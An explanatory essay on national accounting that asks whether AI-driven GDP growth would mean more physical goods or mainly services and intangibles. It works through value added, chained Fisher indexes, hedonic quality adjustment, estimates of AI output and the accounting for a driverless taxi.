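# Would economic growth from AI mean more physical goods, or only more valued services and intangibles?

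## What does GDP measure, and what is "real" growth?

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. It is the standard measure of the size of an economy, and economic growth normally means the rate at which GDP increases after a correction for inflation. Forecasts about artificial intelligence tend to be stated in terms of this rate, and they range from almost no change to explosive growth. GDP includes the money people spend on piano lessons as well as on cars, so it could rise without more cars or houses being made. Whether growth from AI would bring more physical goods, or mostly more of the services and intangible products that people value, depends first on how statisticians calculate GDP.

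In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), an agency of the Commerce Department, does that job. According to BEA's handbook, *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021), the economist Simon Kuznets led the work on the first official estimates of national income. These went to the Senate in 1934, when the government had only fragmentary data to guide its response to the Depression. In the 1940s, US statisticians added estimates of production to help with war planning. In the early 1950s they also began to publish inflation-adjusted, or "real", figures, because inflation had been a worry since the war. The American rules broadly match the System of National Accounts, the international standard, so most of what follows applies to other countries too.

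### One loaf, three totals

The word "final" in the definition prevents double counting. A baker buys flour to make bread, and the price of the bread already covers the flour. Suppose a farmer grows wheat without buying anything and sells it to a miller for 20 cents. The miller grinds it and sells the flour to a baker for 45 cents. The baker sells a loaf to a household for $1.

| | Sales | Bought inputs | Value added | Wages | Profit |
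|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | $0.20 | $0.00 | $0.20 | $0.12 | $0.08 |
| Miller | $0.45 | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.15 | $0.10 |
| Baker | $1.00 | $0.45 | $0.55 | $0.40 | $0.15 |
| Total | $1.65 | $0.65 | $1.00 | $0.67 | $0.33 |

The loaf adds $1 to GDP, which can be calculated in three ways. The first is to add up what final buyers spend, which here is the household's dollar. The second is to add up each producer's value added, which is what its output sells for minus what it paid other producers for inputs. Here those amounts are 20, 25 and 55 cents. The third is to add up the incomes people earned from producing the loaf, 67 cents in wages and 33 cents in profit. The three totals agree because every cent the household pays either becomes wages or profit at the bakery or goes to the bakery's suppliers, who divide it in the same way.

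Adding up all the sales would give $1.65, which counts the wheat three times and the milling twice. Economists call this total gross output, and they call the wheat and flour intermediate inputs. BEA reports that in 2012, US gross output was $29.2 trillion and GDP was $16.3 trillion.

The same arithmetic works for products that aren't physical, including AI. In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, BEA researchers Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) imagine a telephone company that pays a software firm $100 for an AI customer-service program. The software firm buys $20 of inputs such as electricity and rent, so its value added is $80, and its suppliers account for the other $20. The spending is a $100 investment in software. The income is $60 of pay and $40 of gross operating surplus, which is roughly profit before depreciation. GDP is $100 whether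 it is measured by value added, spending or income.

For the whole economy, the spending version is the one most readers will have met:

GDP = household consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

In GDP, investment means newly made things that a business will use for more than a year, plus new housing and changes in stocks of unsold goods. The baker's flour is an intermediate input, but the oven is an investment and so counts as a final purchase. BEA subtracts imports because the other items already include them. When an American buys a foreign-made car, consumption includes the full price, and subtracting the import leaves only the American dealer's margin. Rising share prices don't count towards GDP. If an AI company's share price doubles, its shareholders are richer, but GDP doesn't change because nobody has produced anything.

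In practice the three totals never quite match, because BEA assembles them from different sources. BEA considers the spending data generally more reliable, and it publishes the gap between the spending and income totals as a "statistical discrepancy".

### What falls outside

GDP covers paid work and leaves out most of what households do for themselves. Housework, do-it-yourself projects and caring for one's own family fall outside what accountants call the production boundary. BEA excludes these activities because they are largely self-contained, with little effect on the rest of the economy, and because including them would make the accounts less useful for purposes such as studying business cycles. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, points out that the value a cook adds to ingredients counts toward measured GDP in a restaurant but not at home. Similarly,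 if a mother who has been teaching her son the piano hires a teacher to give the same lessons, GDP rises by the teacher's fee, even though the boy gets no more lessons than before.

GDP also includes some production that is never sold, such as potatoes that a farmer grows and eats, or software that a firm writes for its own use. The largest example is owner-occupied housing. BEA treats homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves and adds an estimate of that rent to GDP, so the total doesn't change when a family buys the house it used to rent. Public schools and police forces sell hardly anything, so BEA values their services at what they cost to provide. Illegal gambling should in principle be counted, but BEA leaves it out because it lacks the data.

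### Goods, services, intangible assets and tonnes

People who call an economy "material" or "weightless" often conflate several ideas. BEA sorts products into goods, services and structures. Goods are mainly tangible products that people can store, such as bread or cars. Services, such as medical care, can't be stored, and customers usually consume them where and when they buy them. Structures include buildings, highways and dams. Despite these definitions, BEA counts certain intangibles, including intellectual property, as goods, and by convention it counts the goods that Americans buy on trips abroad as services.

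An intangible asset is a lasting productive asset without physical form, such as a computer program, a body of research or a trained AI model. Whether something is an asset depends on how long it stays useful, not on whether it is a good or a service. A film studio's master recording is an intangible asset because it may earn money for decades, while a seat at a screening is a service and a disc in a shop is a good. The US accounts count business spending on software and research as investment, as they do spending on machines.

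GDP does not report physical output, which is the amount of material goods made, measured in units, tonnes or similar. Figures for how many cars or how much steel a country made come from other statistics, and the split between goods and services is a poor substitute for them. Airlines, for example, sell a service but burn a great deal of fuel. BEA classes electric utilities, trucking and warehouses as "services-producing" industries, so an extra power station raises the output of services once it is running, although building it counted as goods production.

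Physical counts can also show things that the accounts miss. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that growth in a country's electricity output, which is easy to measure, is a useful indicator of how much AI it uses. They compare AI with the steam engine. If anyone had kept tables of purchases between industries at the time, they would have shown more engines going into the cotton trade and more cotton coming out, but not the rise of the factory system. Seeing that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers.

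Subject to those cautions, private goods-producing industries (farming, mining, construction and manufacturing) have accounted for about 17 percent of US GDP in recent years, private services-producing industries for a little over 70 percent, and government for about 11 percent. Sorted by final product instead of by producer, GDP is around 30 percent goods and a little over 60 percent services, with structures making up the rest. Much of the gap between 17 and 30 percent arises because the price of a good includes the services used to transport and sell it. When a household pays $1 for a loaf in a supermarket, the whole dollar counts as spending on goods, but some of it is value added by the supermarket, the haulage company and the advertising agency, which are all service businesses.

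### From spending to volume

Nominal GDP is the total at current prices. If every price doubled overnight and nothing else changed, nominal GDP would double, but people would have no more goods or services than before. Real GDP is the same total with price changes removed. The two can grow at very different rates. In August 2026, BEA (2026) estimated second-quarter growth at 8.0 percent in nominal terms and 1.5 percent in real terms. Both are annual rates, which show how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Over the quarter, real GDP grew by 0.4 percent. BEA revises these estimates as better data arrive. By November, its estimate of second-quarter real growth was 2.2 percent, and *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (BEA, 2026) put third-quarter real growth at 4.3 percent.

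To remove the effect of price changes, statisticians divide spending by a deflator, a price index that equals 100 in some reference year. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023) gives an example. If buyers spend $14 on a product and its price index is 112, real output is 14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50 at reference-year prices. For the few products with reliable physical counts, statisticians can more directly multiply the quantity by the reference-year price. 25 units at 50 cents each also come to $12.50.

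For most of the economy, no such count exists. BEA has data in dollars and divides them by a price index to calculate quantity, so "real" does not mean "physical". The real output of haircuts or legal advice, for example, is spending on them, adjusted for price changes. An index that overstates a price rise by one percentage point understates real output by about one percent. The resulting quantity is also not a simple count of units, because BEA treats a better product as more product.

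### Adding loaves to lessons

Division by a price index works for one product at a time. An economy turns out millions of them, in units that do not add. A loaf plus a lesson is not two of anything. Statisticians get round this by adding growth rates instead of quantities, and by giving each product a weight equal to its share of spending:

real growth = sum over all products of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

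In Trammell's example, a product that takes 20 percent of spending and grows by 1 percent adds 0.2 percentage points to total growth. The same formula applies to broad groups of industries. In the third quarter of 2025, the real value added of private services-producing industries rose at an annual rate of 5.3 percent (BEA 2026). These industries make up a little over 70 percent of GDP, so they contributed nearly four percentage points of growth.

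Spending shares are used as weights because prices partly reflect what things are worth to people. If people pay ten times as much for a lesson as for a loaf of bread, one more lesson is presumably worth about ten more loaves to them, so it seems reasonable to count it that way. Trammell shows that when everyone has the same tastes, and rich and poor divide their budgets in the same proportions, the resulting index rises exactly when people are better off. Real tastes don't fully meet these conditions, so the link can fail.

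One snag remains. Prices and shares shift between the start of a period and its end, and somebody has to choose which ones to use. BEA's handbook shows how much can hang on this with a basket of apples and oranges. The same quantities of fruit grow by 20 percent at the first year's prices and by 6 percent at the second year's. Since 1996 the featured US figures have used both sets of prices, through a formula named after the economist Irving Fisher. It takes the growth factor at old prices, multiplies it by the growth factor at new prices, and takes the square root. With p for prices, q for quantities and Σ for a sum over all products:

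- Growth factor at old prices (the Laspeyres index) = Σ(old p × new q) ÷ Σ(old p × old q)
- Growth factor at new prices (the Paasche index) = Σ(new p × new q) ÷ Σ(new p × old q)
- Fisher index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

Now take an economy that makes only bread and lessons.

| | Loaves | Price of a loaf | Lessons | Price of a lesson | Nominal GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | $1.00 | 100 | $1.00 | $200 |
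| Year 2 | 100 | $1.00 | 150 | $0.80 | $220 |

Nominal GDP rises from $200 to $220, or 10 percent.

At year 1 prices, year 2's output would have been worth $250, made up of 100 × $1 for bread and 150 × $1 for lessons. Year 1's output was worth $200, so the growth factor is 250 ÷ 200 = 1.25. The share formula gives the same answer. Lessons took half of all spending in year 1 and grew by 50 percent, while bread took the other half and did not grow, so total growth is half of 50 percent, or 25 percent.

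At year 2 prices, year 1's output would have been worth (100 × $1) + (100 × $0.80) = $180. Year 2's output was worth $220. The growth factor is 220 ÷ 180 = 1.222.

The Fisher index is the square root of 1.25 × 1.222, or 1.236. Real GDP has grown by 23.6 percent.

The old prices give the higher figure because each of the 50 extra lessons counts for a full dollar at those prices and only 80 cents at the new ones. In most economies, too, the products whose output grows fastest are often the ones that get cheaper. Until 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of one base year, and it dropped this method because it tended to overstate growth in the years after the base. Statisticians also apply the Fisher formula to prices, using the quantities of the two years as weights. In the example, the price level falls by 11.0 percent, to 0.890 of its earlier level, and 1.236 × 0.890 equals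 1.10, which matches the 10 percent rise in nominal GDP. Real GDP rises more than twice as fast as nominal GDP here because lessons became cheaper.

For longer periods, BEA "chains" the results: it calculates growth between each pair of neighbouring years, using the prices of those two years, and multiplies the growth factors together. If real growth from year 2 to year 3 were 5 percent, the index would be 1.236 × 1.05, or about 1.30. Chaining keeps the weights up to date, but real figures for the parts of GDP no longer add up to the real total, whichever formula a country uses, as the IMF (the International Monetary Fund) notes in its guidance to statisticians. This most often causes mistakes with computers, whose prices have fallen so far that their output in "chained dollars" greatly exaggerates their weight in the economy. BEA advises calculating a component's share from current dollars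 instead. In the same guidance, the IMF accepts chained Laspeyres indexes as an alternative to Fisher's, so two careful statistical offices could publish growth of 25 percent and 23.6 percent for the same bread-and-lessons economy.

Either way, bread output is unchanged. The growth is genuine by the accounts' standard, since people have 50 percent more lessons and value them, but the bakeries use the same amount of flour and the same ovens as before. Suppose instead that bread fell to 80 cents and output rose to 150 loaves, while lessons stayed at 100 and a dollar each. Nominal growth would still be 10 percent, the two quantity indexes would still be 1.25 and 1.222, and real growth would still be 23.6 percent. But this second economy needs 50 percent more flour, and probably more ovens and farmland. Real GDP measures volume weighted by what people pay, and its growth rate is the same in both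 cases, so telling them apart requires separate data on how many loaves were produced.

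## How can output rise when no more objects are made?

In the bread-and-lessons economy, real GDP grew by 23.6 percent without an extra loaf, because people took more lessons. A factory's output can also grow while it makes the same number of objects every year, if the objects get better. Few products stay the same for long, so statisticians can't simply compare this year's prices with last year's. If this year's $1,000 laptop has twice the memory of last year's $1,000 laptop, buyers get more for their money, and a price index that showed no change would miss the improvement. The main technique for accounting for such changes is hedonic adjustment, in which statisticians treat a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimate a price for each one.

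### Pricing a laptop by its features

Suppose a factory sells 1,000 laptops a year at $1,000 each. In the second year it doubles each laptop's memory from 8 to 16 gigabytes and its storage from 256 to 512, but keeps the price the same. To measure how much output has grown, a statistician lists the characteristics buyers care about, such as memory, storage and processor speed, and collects the prices and specifications of many laptops on sale. She then uses a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to estimate how much each characteristic adds to the price. Suppose she finds that 8 more gigabytes of memory add $150 and 256 more gigabytes of storage add $100.

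The second-year laptop would therefore have cost $1,250 in the first year. It sells for $1,000, so the price of a laptop of constant quality has fallen by 20 percent. The factory's revenue is $1 million in both years. Dividing the second year's revenue by 0.80 gives $1.25 million at first-year prices, so real output has grown by 25 percent. The factory made 1,000 laptops in each year, with the same cases, keyboards and screens.

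Statisticians often pool both years' data and estimate everything in one equation:

ln(price) = a + b × memory + c × storage + … + d × (1 if sold in the second year, 0 if sold in the first)

The terms in b and c account for the part of the price that depends on features, so d is the change in the price of an unchanged laptop. Here d would be about −0.22, which is again a fall of 20 percent, because e^−0.22 is 0.80.

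The results can look odd to shoppers. The US consumer price index for computers and related goods fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. As the economics blog Conversable Economist explains, a machine with the specifications of a standard 2005 model had become that much cheaper, but households were not paying three-quarters less for a computer. By 2018, few people would have wanted the 2005 model. Average prices can even rise while quality-adjusted prices fall. Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that notebook computers had become more expensive on average because buyers had moved to better models.

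A simpler technique, which economists call a matched-model index, is to compare only the models that were on sale in both periods. It works well if sellers cut the price of an old model when a better one arrives. If they replace the old laptop with a better one at the same price, as in the example, there is nothing to match, and the statistician records no price fall and no growth in output.

### Better chips in American factories

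The choice of technique matters most where quality changes fastest. Houseman (2018) notes in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* that BEA began to apply hedonic methods to computer prices in the mid-1980s. Between 1997 and 2011, the producer price index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles most US price indexes, fell by 52 percent a year for microprocessors, 36 percent for portable computers and 28 percent for desktops. If prices fell by 36 percent a year, a company with constant revenue would show real growth of 56 percent a year, since 1 ÷ 0.64 is 1.56.

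Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon (2015), in *Measuring Manufacturing*, calculated how much the computer industry affected the growth figures for American manufacturing. Between 1997 and 2007, real value added grew by 3.6 percent a year in manufacturing, compared with 2.9 percent in the whole economy. Without computers and electronic products, manufacturing grew by only 1.2 percent a year. The computer industry accounted for just 10 to 13 percent of manufacturing's value added, but its real value added rose by 22 percent a year. An industry's contribution to real growth is roughly its share multiplied by its growth rate. At the midpoint share of 11.5 percent, the computer industry contributed about 2.5 percentage points (11.5 percent of 22), and the rest of manufacturing contributed about 1.1 points (88.5 percent of 1.2), for a total of 3.6.

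Total manufacturing output was higher in 2011 than in 2000, but output excluding the computer industry fell about 5 percent. Manufacturing growth in some states depended almost entirely on chips. Oregon's manufacturing sector grew 15.1 percent a year from 1997 to 2007, the fastest in the country, but only 1.1 percent a year excluding computers and electronics.

The pattern goes back to around 1980. Houseman calculates that manufacturing grew almost exactly as fast as the private sector from 1947 to 1979, and leaving out computers makes little difference. From 1979 to 2000 manufacturing still appeared to keep pace, growing at 97 percent of the private sector's rate, but that figure falls to 45 percent when the computer industry is excluded from both series.

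Houseman and colleagues attribute the growth largely to better products, with improved designs and denser circuits that let a chip of a given size do far more. They also report that the share of the world's personal computers assembled in the United States, counted in units, fell from about 12 percent in 2001 to 5 percent in 2012. World production was growing, so the falling share doesn't prove that American plants assembled fewer computers. But the dollar value of US computer shipments was roughly flat from 2002 until the 2008 recession and then dropped steeply.

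Semiconductors are a partial exception. US capacity grew by 4.2 percent a year between 2000 and 2013, from 1.18 million to 2.04 million wafers a month (a wafer is the disc of silicon from which a manufacturer cuts chips). This physical growth is still tiny compared with the quality adjustment. When the price index for microprocessors falls by 52 percent a year, constant revenue is counted as output that more than doubles every year.

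Many commentators took the official totals as a count of goods. Houseman cites a *New York Times* article from late 2016 which reported that the "value of stuff made in America" was at a record high, even after adjusting for inflation, and that automation explained the missing factory jobs. She responds that in most manufacturing industries, the amount of goods made in American factories had grown relatively little in 40 years. Her evidence is also price-adjusted value rather than a count of objects, but quality adjustments were much smaller outside the computer industry, so the two measures should be closer there. The growth in computing was still real, because a 2007 processor could do far more than a 1997 one and people wanted that extra capability.

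### Too little adjustment, or too much?

Economists disagree about whether the official adjustments are the right size. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, that they are too small. They study total factor productivity, which rises when output grows by more than labour, capital and other inputs can account for. In manufacturing it rose 1.2 percent a year from 1987 to 2009, then fell slightly between 2009 and 2023. Nearly all of the growth since 1987 came from computers and electronics, where productivity rose 7 to 8 percent a year until 2009 and 1.2 percent a year afterwards. In the other manufacturing industries, taken together, it barely changed over the whole period.

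The paper's argument about missing quality starts with the separate indexes BLS compiles for what consumers pay and what producers charge. BLS makes hedonic adjustments to 36 of the 273 basic items in the consumer index, but to only three narrow categories of producer prices, two of which it added as late as 2016 and 2018. BEA uses mostly consumer indexes to deflate household spending on goods and mostly producer indexes to deflate factory output. If both captured quality equally well, they should show similar price changes for the same product.

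Consumer and industry price measures differ widely for televisions. From 1997 to 2023, the consumer price of televisions fell by 15.4 percent a year, while the deflator for the industry that makes audio and video equipment fell by 1.1 percent a year. At those rates, equipment that cost $1,000 in 1997 would cost, at the same quality, less than $20 in 2023 by the consumer measure and about $750 by the industry one. The industry deflator also covers other equipment, such as loudspeakers, but consumer prices for those products fell quickly too. Across all durable goods, prices rose 2.6 percentage points a year faster by the producer and import measures than by the consumer ones.

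Atalay and colleagues estimate that, if the consumer price indexes are right, official figures understate productivity growth by about 0.65 percentage points a year in manufacturing as a whole and by 5.5 points in computers and electronics. The correction is smaller than the price gap might suggest because manufacturers also buy components, and if components have improved more than the statistics show, manufacturers have also used more inputs than the statistics show. For the same reason, they estimate that official figures overstate productivity growth outside manufacturing by 0.25 points a year. Household spending in GDP already reflects the steeper fall in television prices, so for consumer goods the correction largely changes how much productivity growth is attributed to each industry.

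In *Dark Matter* (2025), Alwyn Young, an economist at the London School of Economics, finds an error in the opposite direction. He concludes that the statistics overstate the output of industries that use computer and electronic components in their products, such as carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and the electronics industry itself. He thinks the statistics exaggerate what these industries achieve with the components.

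Young's test uses prices and purchases to check recorded productivity. When an industry becomes more productive, its costs fall, so its price should drop and other industries should buy more of its output. Young estimated the size of these responses using data on 59 American industries from 1997 to 2021. Prices and purchases departed further from what recorded productivity would predict in industries where electronic components made up a larger share of costs. He infers that the statistics overstate an industry's output growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year for every 1 percent of its costs spent on these components.

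If the statistics exaggerate a supplier's output, they also exaggerate its customers' inputs, which makes the customers look less productive than they are. Young finds evidence of both. Recorded productivity growth is higher in industries that use many electronic components and lower in industries whose suppliers do. The results hold when he leaves out any single industry, and no other input shows as robust a pattern. For motor vehicles, his correction would remove 1.8 percentage points from recorded value-added growth of 3.1 percent a year. For the whole private sector, it would remove 0.3 points from growth of 2.3 percent a year, or about an eighth.

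Young also suggests how even careful statisticians could exaggerate growth in output. A laptop that has been on the market for a year will be too slow for new software sooner after purchase than one bought at launch, so a buyer who pays less for it also gets less. A statistician who treats it as the same product will record a pure price cut. Keen buyers also tend to pay the launch price, while later discounts go to people who value the product less, so the benefit is smaller than the price cut implies. For cars, statisticians often ask the manufacturer what new features cost and count that cost as added quality, so a catalytic converter that the government requires counts as a benefit to the driver equal to its cost.

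A weak point in his estimate is the assumption that electronic components affect an industry's prices and sales only by changing its productivity. If industries that use a lot of electronics also gained or lost market power, for example, that could produce a similar discrepancy.

The two papers are hard to reconcile. For computers and electronics, Atalay and colleagues would add 5.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Young would take 5.1 points a year off output growth. Neither correction would change the number of televisions or cars made. Much depends on whether more hedonic adjustment makes a price index more accurate. Atalay and colleagues assume it does, and they cite detailed studies of communications equipment, data storage and semiconductors in which producer indexes missed price declines. They concede that the consumer indexes could be wrong instead, and Young's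 account of durable goods gives a reason why they might be. Both papers infer quality from mismatches between other statistics rather than measuring it directly, so even the direction of the error remains uncertain.

### AI output at constant quality

AI raises the same problem in a more extreme form, because models improve faster than computers ever did and have no physical units to count instead. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) made the first attempt to estimate total US AI output, adjusted for quality. They count both inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, and the training and research that produce new models.

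They estimate total spending on AI computing from electricity use. They take projections of how much power US AI data centres use, work out how many hours the chips ran from each chip's power draw, and multiply those hours by the going hourly rent for that type of chip. The total includes an implied rent for companies that run their own chips, much as BEA treats homeowners as their own tenants. It comes to $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growth of about 145 percent a year. Computing capacity grew faster, by about 213 percent a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, capacity rose from 1.1 million in 2023 to 10.7 million in 2025.

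Converting spending into real output requires a price index. The index for inference uses records from OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, to track the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests. Providers charge by the token, which is roughly a fragment of a word. Within a given performance level, the price per token fell by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier. But models also gave longer answers, using about 2.2 times as many tokens each year on the same kind of question. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much AI output of a given quality (35 divided by 2.2), a price fall of 94 percent.

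The growth of inference output follows from two numbers. In 2025, spending was 2.42 times its level in 2024, and each dollar bought 16 times as much:

2.42 × 16 ≈ 39

Quality-adjusted inference output was roughly 39 times as large as a year before. For training, Korinek and McKelvey rely on an earlier estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by about two-thirds a year. Combined with the growth in computing capacity, this decline makes training output almost nine times as large each year.

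They assume that companies split their computing evenly between inference and training, because there is hardly any data on the actual split, and arrive at total growth of 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025. These figures are simple averages of the growth rates for the two uses, which amounts to weighting by old prices. The Fisher formula, applied to the same annual figures, would give about 1,750 percent, because the choice of formula alone can change the result by 500 percentage points when prices move this fast.

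Only a small part of the growth in inference is physical. The table shows how much each quantity multiplied between 2024 and 2025.

| | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Electricity costs | 2.0 |
| Spending on computing | 2.4 |
| Computing capacity | 3.1 |
| Quality-adjusted inference output | 39 |

Computing capacity grew 3.1-fold, so a further factor of about 12 must come from models that deliver the same performance with less computing, which requires no extra chips or buildings.

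### "AI GDP" and actual GDP

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP". They imagine all data centres and AI laboratories on an island that buys electricity and human labour from the mainland and sells AI services to it. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it buys. For 2025, they put training, which counts as investment, at $110 billion and AI services at $164 billion. Subtracting $12 billion for power and $11 billion for labour leaves about $250 billion, roughly the revenue of US passenger airlines. The services figure assumes that AI services are worth 1.5 times the spending on inference computing, based on data about AI companies' profit margins, rather than using recorded sales.

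Korinek and McKelvey's measure of AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent in real terms in both 2024 and 2025. Valued in 2023 dollars, it rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, more than the entire US economy produced in 2023. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so BEA's warning about chained-dollar figures for computers applies even more strongly here. Real semiconductor output also grew rapidly for decades while remaining a small share of GDP, though Korinek and McKelvey think rising computing prices could weaken this pattern in AI.

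Korinek and McKelvey calculate that AI would have added 2 percentage points to US real growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025 if all its improvement had passed into final output. By the share formula, even a product with 0.1 percent of spending contributes 2 points if it grows by 2,000 percent. But they present their estimates as upper bounds, because businesses use most AI output as an intermediate input, and better input adds to real GDP only to the extent that final products get better or more plentiful. If a bank's chatbot becomes 16 times cheaper to run but gives customers the same answers, they gain little, at least until the bank lowers its fees. Korinek and McKelvey don't think AI has yet distorted the headline GDP figures by much.

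### Testing the AI estimates

The price index is the least reliable step. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined about 21,000 posted prices with 4,600 scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. From January 2025 to July 2026, a matched-model index, which tracks the prices of the same models over time, fell by only about 7 percent a year, because developers mostly released better models at similar prices and left the prices of existing ones alone. A hedonic index, which adjusts prices for quality, fell by about 40 percent a year, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 percent. Other estimates vary widely. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means they fall by 47 and 36 percent a year. Emberson and Roodman, whose work Zhu reviews, estimate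 that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

These choices greatly affect measured output. The next table applies four of the price measures to the 2.42-fold rise in spending in 2025. The periods don't match exactly, so the results are only illustrative.

| How the price is measured | Annual fall in price | Inference output multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at each performance level (Korinek and McKelvey's method) | 94% | 39 |
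| Cost of completing a task (Emberson and Roodman) | 92% | 31 |
| Hedonic index of posted prices | 40% | 4.0 |
| Matched models | 7% | 2.6 |

The steep price falls at the top of the table apply to a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. A GDP deflator has to cover what buyers in general pay, including those who stay with an expensive model, so the 94 percent figure probably exaggerates the growth of AI output as national accountants would define it. By contrast, the 7 percent figure leaves out nearly all the improvement, and Zhu notes that BLS uses the matched-model method, without hedonic adjustment, for software in the consumer price index. Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted fall in the price of a completed task. This doesn't refute Emberson and Roodman, because the data Zhu used covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in their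 study.

All the quality-adjusted estimates also depend on benchmarks, which are an uncertain guide to ability. Some test questions leak into developers' training data, so later models score better without being more capable. Zhu looked for signs of this in the benchmarks that anchor the capability scale and flagged six. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models, but it cut the estimated rate of price decline by about half under two of three ways of handling measurement error. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, and benchmarks measure that much less reliably than they measure which model is better.

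Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not measure its value to users. Conversable Economist points out that extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to some level and little beyond it. Someone who wants a routine email drafted gains almost nothing from a model that can also solve research problems. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this, and add that people often use powerful models for simple jobs. Their spending figures also don't prove that users got their money's worth, because they are based on the cost of running chips and not on what customers paid. Their estimates are better evidence of how fast the capacity to produce AI output is growing than of how much users have gained.

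They expect growth in computing capacity to be more closely linked to GDP if AI can do more of the work that people now do. At present, a new model is usually compared with last year's, and the price of last year's performance falls sharply within months. Once an AI system can replace an employee, the relevant comparison is with the employee's wage. The price of AI services might then fall more slowly or even rise, and growth in computing capacity would add to GDP more directly.

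## What do the accounts record when AI replaces a worker?

When an AI system takes over someone's job, the worker's wage disappears from the national accounts, and a smaller payment to an AI company usually takes its place. Whether GDP rises or falls depends on how the product's price changes and what the worker does next.

### A taxi trip without a driver

Suppose a taxi firm charges households $100 for a trip to the airport. It spends $20 on fuel, tyres and other materials and pays the driver $60, which leaves $20 of profit. All its suppliers are domestic, so the trip adds $100 to GDP. The firm then replaces the driver with AI software that costs $15 a trip.

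| | Human driver | AI, same fare | AI, lower fare | Imported AI, same fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $100 | $100 | $55 | $100 |
| Materials | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| AI software | $0 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Wages | $60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Taxi firm's profit | $20 | $65 | $20 | $65 |
| GDP from the trip | $100 | $100 | $55 | $85 |

If the firm keeps charging $100, GDP doesn't change, because the household still spends $100 on a trip. The driver's $60 becomes $45 of extra profit for the taxi firm and $15 of revenue for the AI company. The $15 adds nothing to GDP because the software is an intermediate input, like the fuel, and the fare already includes its cost. Coyle and Poquiz give driverless taxis as an example of income shifting from workers to the owners of technology.

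If rival firms buy the same software, competition may push the fare down. At $55, the firm earns the same $20 profit as before, and nominal GDP from the trip falls by $45. Real GDP stays the same because the household still gets one trip. The price index drops from 100 to 55, and $55 ÷ 0.55 is $100. The household has $45 more to spend on other things and the AI company takes in $15 more, which together equal the $60 the driver has lost.

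This result holds only if statisticians count the lower fare. If their price index tracks fares only at firms that still employ drivers, it will stay at 100, and they will record a 45 percent fall in real output even though nobody has made fewer trips.

If the AI comes from a foreign company and the fare stays at $100, GDP falls to $85 because that company now does work that a domestic driver used to do. The subtraction of imports doesn't cause the fall, because imports are not part of GDP, as a post on the economics site Econlib points out.

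### What the driver does next

In all these cases the household makes one trip in one car. Replacing the driver has added no physical goods, apart from any chips and power equipment the AI company needed. Further growth has to come from what people do with the labour and money the AI has freed.

Suppose the driver takes up laying patios, and customers pay $60 for his labour. This adds $60 to real GDP. If the chips, electricity and engineers behind the AI would otherwise have produced $15 of something else, the net gain is $45, the same amount by which the cost of providing the trip has fallen. Economists call this result Hulten's theorem. Imas gives a larger example in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, in which wages in one sector amount to 10 percent of GDP. If AI cuts those wages to zero, GDP rises by 10 percent. The calculation works only if the displaced workers find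 other jobs.

GDP would gain the same $60 if the driver taught swimming instead. But patios need paving slabs and sand, which means more work for quarries and haulage firms, while swimming lessons in an existing pool need almost no materials. Which job he finds depends partly on what passengers want to buy with the money they save on fares. If the fare has stayed at $100, it depends on the taxi firm's owners, who might spend their extra profit on a boat or restaurant meals, or lend it to a company that builds data centres. Replacing workers can therefore lead to more goods or more services. Imas notes that workers moved from farms to factories as farming became more efficient, and later from factories into services.

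A lower fare may also persuade people to travel more. If households take two $55 trips instead of one $100 trip, nominal GDP from taxis rises to $110 and real output doubles. Total spending on taxis rises only if trips increase by more than about 82 percent (100 ÷ 55 ≈ 1.82). Some of the growth in real output is physical, because two trips use twice as much fuel and the firm may need more cars.

Producing more desk work may take little more than extra computing. *AI Dark Output*, a 2026 article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, considers a fall in the cost of a literature review from $2,000 to $2. Companies that could rarely afford a review might then order one before every project. But because the reviews would be intermediate inputs, they would count towards real GDP only through what the companies sell.

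### AI that businesses buy from each other

Highfill and colleagues give an example in which a software company pays $25 for three months' access to an AI code generator and uses it to write a program that it sells for $100. GDP in the example is $100, of which $25 is value added by the AI provider and $75 by the software company. They warn against treating the $25 as the full contribution of AI. If the code generator made the company's programmers more productive, the benefit is part of the company's profit, and the accounts don't show it separately.

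Lasting software that a company develops for itself counts as investment instead. In another of their examples, a telephone company does $50 of research and then writes $50 of customer-service software, and together these add $100 to GDP.

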